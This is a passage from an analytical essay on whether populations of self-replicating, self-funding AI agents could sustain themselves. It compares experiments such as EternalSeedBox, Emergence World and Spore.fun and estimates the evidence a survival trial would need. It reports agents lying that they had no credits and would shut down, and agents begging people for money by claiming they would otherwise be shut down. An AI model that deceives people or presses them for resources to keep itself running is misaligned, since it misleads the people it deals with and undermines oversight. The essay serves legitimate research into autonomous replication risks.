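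The essay compares such agents to computer viruses and cites Emotet, a malicious program that police from eight countries jointly attacked in 2021. They seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. Removing the running copies of a program may therefore not be enough to eliminate it, though Emotet's criminal operators had a reason to bring it back.

A stored file, unlike a seed, needs a person or another program to start it. It also needs money. The agent can pay for its own restart if its old wallet and key have survived, but after a theft somebody else must provide the funds. A restart by a person then has the same effect on population size as a new release.

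Shaffer's definition applies to an isolated population, so a minimum for agents should leave out restarts that depend on outsiders. The number of usable backups is worth reporting separately, along with who can start them and whether those parties can still pay. Restarted agents may do well if a brief payment freeze killed the previous group and has since ended, but if that group couldn't earn the replacement margin, each restarted group will face the same problem and decline again.

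## Comparing the calculation with populations that have been run

A direct test of the calculations would need a complete record of births and deaths among agents that live on thin earnings, pay for their own copies, and can go bankrupt or lose their accounts. No published trial meets all these conditions. The closest is EternalSeedBox, a fleet of file-sharing servers whose published results come from simulation.

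### How EternalSeedBox's nodes decide

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a network of rented servers, called nodes, that each have their own Bitcoin wallet and share freely licensed videos over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A person starts the first node, and the nodes then rent servers for their copies from SporeStack, a company that takes Bitcoin through an automated service. The nodes follow fixed rules instead of consulting a language model, so the simulation tests the finances of copying without depending on an agent's judgement.

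The simulation ran the nodes' real code on one workstation, with a private Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack's service in place of the real ones. A simulated day took about 22 seconds. Every 12 hours, by its own clock, a node checks its finances and works down a list:

1. If less than two days remain on its server lease, it sends all its Bitcoin to the richest node it can find and lets the lease run out.
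2. If less than 30 days remain, it buys enough credit to cover another 30 days.
3. If it can afford a copy, it makes one.
4. Otherwise, it waits for the next check.

With the standard settings, a node can afford a copy only if it would have enough money left for 90 more days of rent. The copy gets a server for 30 days, plus 40% of the Bitcoin its parent still holds after paying for that server.

### €10,000 and no income

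In one run, the first node received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 nodes, with every birth in the first 25 days. The first node died on day 49 and the last on day 153.

The €10,000 fixed the fleet's total lifetime at about 3,060 node-days before the run began, however the fleet divided the money. Rent was €3.27 per node per day, and the only other expense was small transaction fees. With 33 nodes, the average was 93 days each.

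The copying rule determined how many nodes shared the money. Suppose a node's reserve would pay for *R* days of rent. It has already prepaid 30 of those days on its own server and must spend another 30 on the copy's, so it can divide the remaining *R* − 60. After giving away 40% of that, it has

*R − 30 − 0.4(R − 60) = 0.6R − 6 days.*

This is at least 90 if *R* is at least 160. The first node starts with 3,060 days and can make six copies. The richer copies can then make their own, until no node has 160 days left. Applying the rule by hand gives 28 nodes, which is reasonably close to the simulation's 33. The difference probably comes from an inherited setting that changed how much each node kept back. Dogariu and Pouwelse also trace the most common lifespan, about 90 days, to the reserve that parents had to keep.

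A lone node that never copied itself could have lasted more than eight years on the same money. Copying looks wasteful here only because no node could lose its account. If nodes lost their accounts at the invented agent's rate of 0.5% a day, a lone node would last 200 days on average and lose most of the €10,000 with its account. At the same rate, 33 nodes with 93 days' money each would run for about 2,450 node-days in total.

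### Income at several times the rent

In the other run, the first node started with about €1,000, and the experimenters paid the nodes as if they had customers. The fleet grew to about 70 nodes in 60 days, doubling roughly every ten days. It then varied between about 40 and 80 nodes until day 510, when the workstation crashed. There were 268 births and 190 deaths during the run.

This small population appears to last, but its margins were wide. The experimenters set daily payouts between eight and ten times the fleet's rent. The private Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments, so the average node received about four and a half times its rent while income was on. At that ratio, the invented agent would earn $45 a day, leaving a margin of $35, nearly twelve times its replacement margin.

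The total payout also rose in proportion to the number of nodes. Sixty nodes received twice as much as 30, so crowding could not reduce the income per node. The fleet would therefore have kept growing as long as the payments grew with it.

An artificial limit stopped the fleet's growth instead. The workstation could run only about 60 nodes reliably, so the experimenters cut off all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the number fell to 40. This kept the population within that range. Otherwise, the fleet would have outgrown the workstation. If income had stayed off, the nodes would have used up their savings and died, as they did in the first run.

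The switch also makes the ratio of births to deaths misleading. Over the whole run there were 1.4 births for every death, but most of the excess births came in the first 60 days. After that, births exceeded deaths by only about ten, because the experimenters alternately encouraged growth and stopped it.

Dogariu and Pouwelse describe the run as a test of the copying machinery under favourable income, and leave open whether customers would pay. They estimate that the fleet's storage costs €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the usual commercial price for raw storage. They expect to find customers among people whose content other services won't host and who might pay extra to keep it available.

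They conclude, however, that the fleet can sustain itself when its income covers the rent. That conclusion depends on the simulation leaving out account loss and including little cost for a copy beyond its server and starting money. If 0.5% of nodes lost their accounts each day, and each lost 90 days' rent in reserve with its account, the fleet would lose an average of 0.45 days' rent per node per day. Its income would then have to be 45% above its rent.

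Transferring a dying node's money would do little to reduce this loss. A ban comes without a two-day warning, so a banned node may be unable to send its money away. A node that has time to send its money usually has little left, since it would otherwise have renewed its lease.

### Caution and a single seller

The inherited setting, called caution, determines how much money a node must keep after making a copy. It can range from 0.35 to 0.9, equivalent to 81 to 114 days of rent. Each copy's caution differs slightly from its parent's. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious nodes to copy more slowly but survive better when income stopped.

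Only half of this prediction held. After day 200, the less cautious half of the nodes made copies at 2.9% a day while income was on, compared with 2.0% for the more cautious half. When income was off, the more cautious half died slightly faster, at 0.88% a day compared with 0.66%. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest the pauses in income were too short for a larger reserve to matter. This result fits the earlier calculation that small reserves suit agents with good margins, but we can infer little from it about agents with thin ones.

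They also conclude that selection favoured less cautious nodes, but the evidence for this is weaker. They divided the nodes into three bands by caution, and on day 450 the most cautious band made up about 43% of the live population and the least cautious about 40%. The difference in death rates could easily be chance. It would be only borderline significant even if the comparison included all 190 deaths, and it includes only those after day 200 and during pauses.

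The simulation left out several shocks that could affect every node. All the nodes rent only from SporeStack, so a price rise would slow copying across the whole fleet, and an outage would stop it without warning. Each node also checks the same code repository every minute and installs whatever it finds there without verifying who wrote it, so anyone who took over the repository could stop all the nodes at once.

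### Replacement by rule or by vote

In some other experiments, agents can go bankrupt but the population can't die out. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. Agents pay rent, and they earn money when their steps lead to a reward. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below zero, then adds altered versions of rich and failed agents until the population is back at its set size.

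The market made the group much better at its tasks. On a mathematics test, one population of agents built on a small model improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered average accuracy only from 43.9% to 41.8%. The increase would probably have harmed a population far more if it had to pay for its own replacements.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) uses a similar rule. It follows 20 agents for 25 rounds and replaces each bankrupt agent with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. Experiments like these can show which agents do better, but not whether the best agents earn enough to replace the rest. A population could keep improving while losing money on average.

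*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behaved towards one another by putting ten in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others, so a town's population could go extinct. Adding a new agent required a proposal with at least 70% support, so agents could not reproduce individually.

No town gained a new agent. All ten agents survived in the towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and none survived in those run by Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. In a mixed-model town, three survived. They tried to add a fourth agent and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared, even though the town hall marked the proposal as implemented.

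The result shows that the choice of model can affect survival, although Akkil and colleagues report only one representative run for each town. It gives no useful estimate of a birth rate, because an individual agent could not use its savings to copy itself, and the two towns that kept all their agents never made a proposal whose main aim was to add more.

### Spore.fun and other live agents

One live population, Spore.fun, has a partial record of births and deaths. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies this experiment, which launched in December 2024 with agents that traded on real cryptocurrency markets. Each agent issued a meme coin, a token whose price depends mainly on online attention, and promoted it on social media. The proceeds paid for the agent's computing. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring. If the coin didn't reach that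 value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down.

The founder had two offspring, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By May 2025 only the founder was still running, so there had been 13 births and 13 deaths.

Any population that starts with one agent and returns to one must have had as many deaths as births, so the equal totals do not show that the population was in balance. The decline in copying across generations is more informative. The founder's two offspring averaged three copies each, the next generation averaged two thirds of a copy, and the one after that averaged a quarter. Conditions probably got worse, which would fit the slump in meme coins that Hu and Rong mention, but with so few agents, chance could also have played a large part.

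Spore.fun is also a poor test of thin margins, because agents earned the right to copy themselves through speculation in their coins, which could make them rich within hours. The founder's wallet held $114,072 in May 2025. The developers also helped the agents survive. Trading bots bought new coins as soon as they appeared and, according to Hu and Rong, wiped out one generation of agents before the developers changed the launch procedure.

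*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an earlier program that ran on a test network in 2022. Its copying code worked, but money on a test network has no value, so the run is not evidence that the program could support itself financially.

Larger numbers are available for agents in general, but they are not counts of births. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains. It classifies 49.5% of the registrations as empty and another 47.0% as templates with little later activity. Only 0.9% are "genuine", so treating each registration as a birth would greatly overstate the number of working agents.

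*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, February 2026), a summary of an interview with the founder of the company behind the Automaton software, reported that thousands of Automaton agents were already running. Even if the figure is right, people may have launched and funded nearly all of them.

This is true of the trading agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). Users created them on the DXAP platform between June and August 2026, mostly with $10,000 in pretend money. As a group, the agents lost money and did worse than comparable human traders. Their number could still have grown if new users kept arriving.

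### How many births and deaths a verdict needs

One can treat each birth or death in a population as the toss of a coin. In a critical population, births and deaths are equally likely. If there are 1.2 births for every death, 54.5% of the tosses are births. Telling such a coin from a fair one takes about 480 tosses, or about 240 births and 240 deaths. For a ratio of *r* births per death, the number needed of each is roughly

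*8 ÷ (ln r)².*

The minimum of about 240 births and 240 deaths follows from the typical error in the logarithm of the measured ratio, √(1/births + 1/deaths), and the usual requirement that a result be at least two typical errors from no difference. With that many, a population whose true ratio is 1.2 has only about an even chance of passing the test. It needs about 470 of each for an 80% chance.

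The table applies the formula to the invented agent. The last column assumes that an average of 100 agents are running.

| Daily margin | Births per death | Births and deaths needed, of each | Time with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.30 | 1.1 | 880 | 4.6 years |
| $3.60 | 1.2 | 240 | 14 months |
| $4.50 | 1.5 | 49 | 11 weeks |
| $6.00 | 2.0 | 17 | 3 weeks |

At a margin of $3.60, the trial needs about 44,000 agent-days, during which customers would have to pay the agents about $600,000. By comparison, the 15 real businesses that Andon Labs tested in late 2026 took in a total of $826.

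A rapid decline is much easier to detect. At a margin of 50 cents a day, agents make only one copy for every six deaths, so about eight copies or deaths would usually be enough to show that the population is shrinking. A hundred agents would produce that many in two weeks. A trial could therefore quickly show that many thin-margin populations can't sustain themselves, but it might take years to confirm that a population only just does.

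Financial records can shorten the wait, because the birth rate can be calculated from the margin and the copy cost. The earlier estimate of 2,500 agent-days for telling $3.60 from $3 assumed that the replacement margin was already known. A real trial would also have to measure the rate of account loss, which raises the total to about 22,500 agent-days, half of what counting births and deaths requires. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for about 110 agents to lose their accounts.

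These figures also assume that agents die independently. If a single ban removes 69 agents in one afternoon, the experimenters have observed only one event and learned little about the ordinary rate of account loss.

The existing records fall well short of these standards. Taken at face value, Spore.fun's 13 births and 13 deaths are compatible with any underlying ratio of births to deaths from about 0.5 to 2.2. EternalSeedBox's 268 births and 190 deaths would easily pass the statistical test for growth, but the experimenters' payments produced that growth. The single-agent tests by Bottleneck Labs and others measured earnings and included no births.

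### What a decisive trial would record

A trial that could settle whether a population sustains itself would keep at least the following records:

- the date each agent started, its parent and who paid for it;
- the full price of each copy, including failed attempts, and how much of that money became the copy's reserve;
- every agent's daily income and costs, with gifts, subsidies and unpaid human help listed separately;
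- the date and cause of each death, the money lost with it and any later restart;
- the age of each agent still running at the end;
- the wallet, model provider, host and version of the code that each agent used, which would show whether several deaths had one cause;
- everything the experimenters did to help or limit the population.

EternalSeedBox's median lifespan of 60 days includes the ages of about 80 nodes that were still running, so it understates how long nodes lived. Comparing births minus deaths with the change in population can also reveal missing entries, since the two should be equal. For EternalSeedBox's second run, the births and deaths imply 78 nodes at the end, while the lifespan data show 80. A difference of two nodes is too small to matter in that run, but it would matter in a population of eight.

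The financial records should come from wallets and bills, because agents can misreport how much money they have. In Emergence World's Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down, although it still had some. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents on the open internet that ask people for $20 and say they will be shut down without it. Such a message is not evidence that an agent is about to shut down, and any money it brings in should be counted as a gift.

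The experimenters could test for crowding by stopping a randomly chosen half of the agents and checking whether the others then earn more. They would also have to decide beforehand what to do if the population began to fail. EternalSeedBox's income returned whenever only 40 nodes were left, and Masumori and colleagues gave their six OpenLife agents an allowance when none could earn enough to cover its costs. A survival trial would have to rule out such rescues, or record the population as extinct on the day of the first one.
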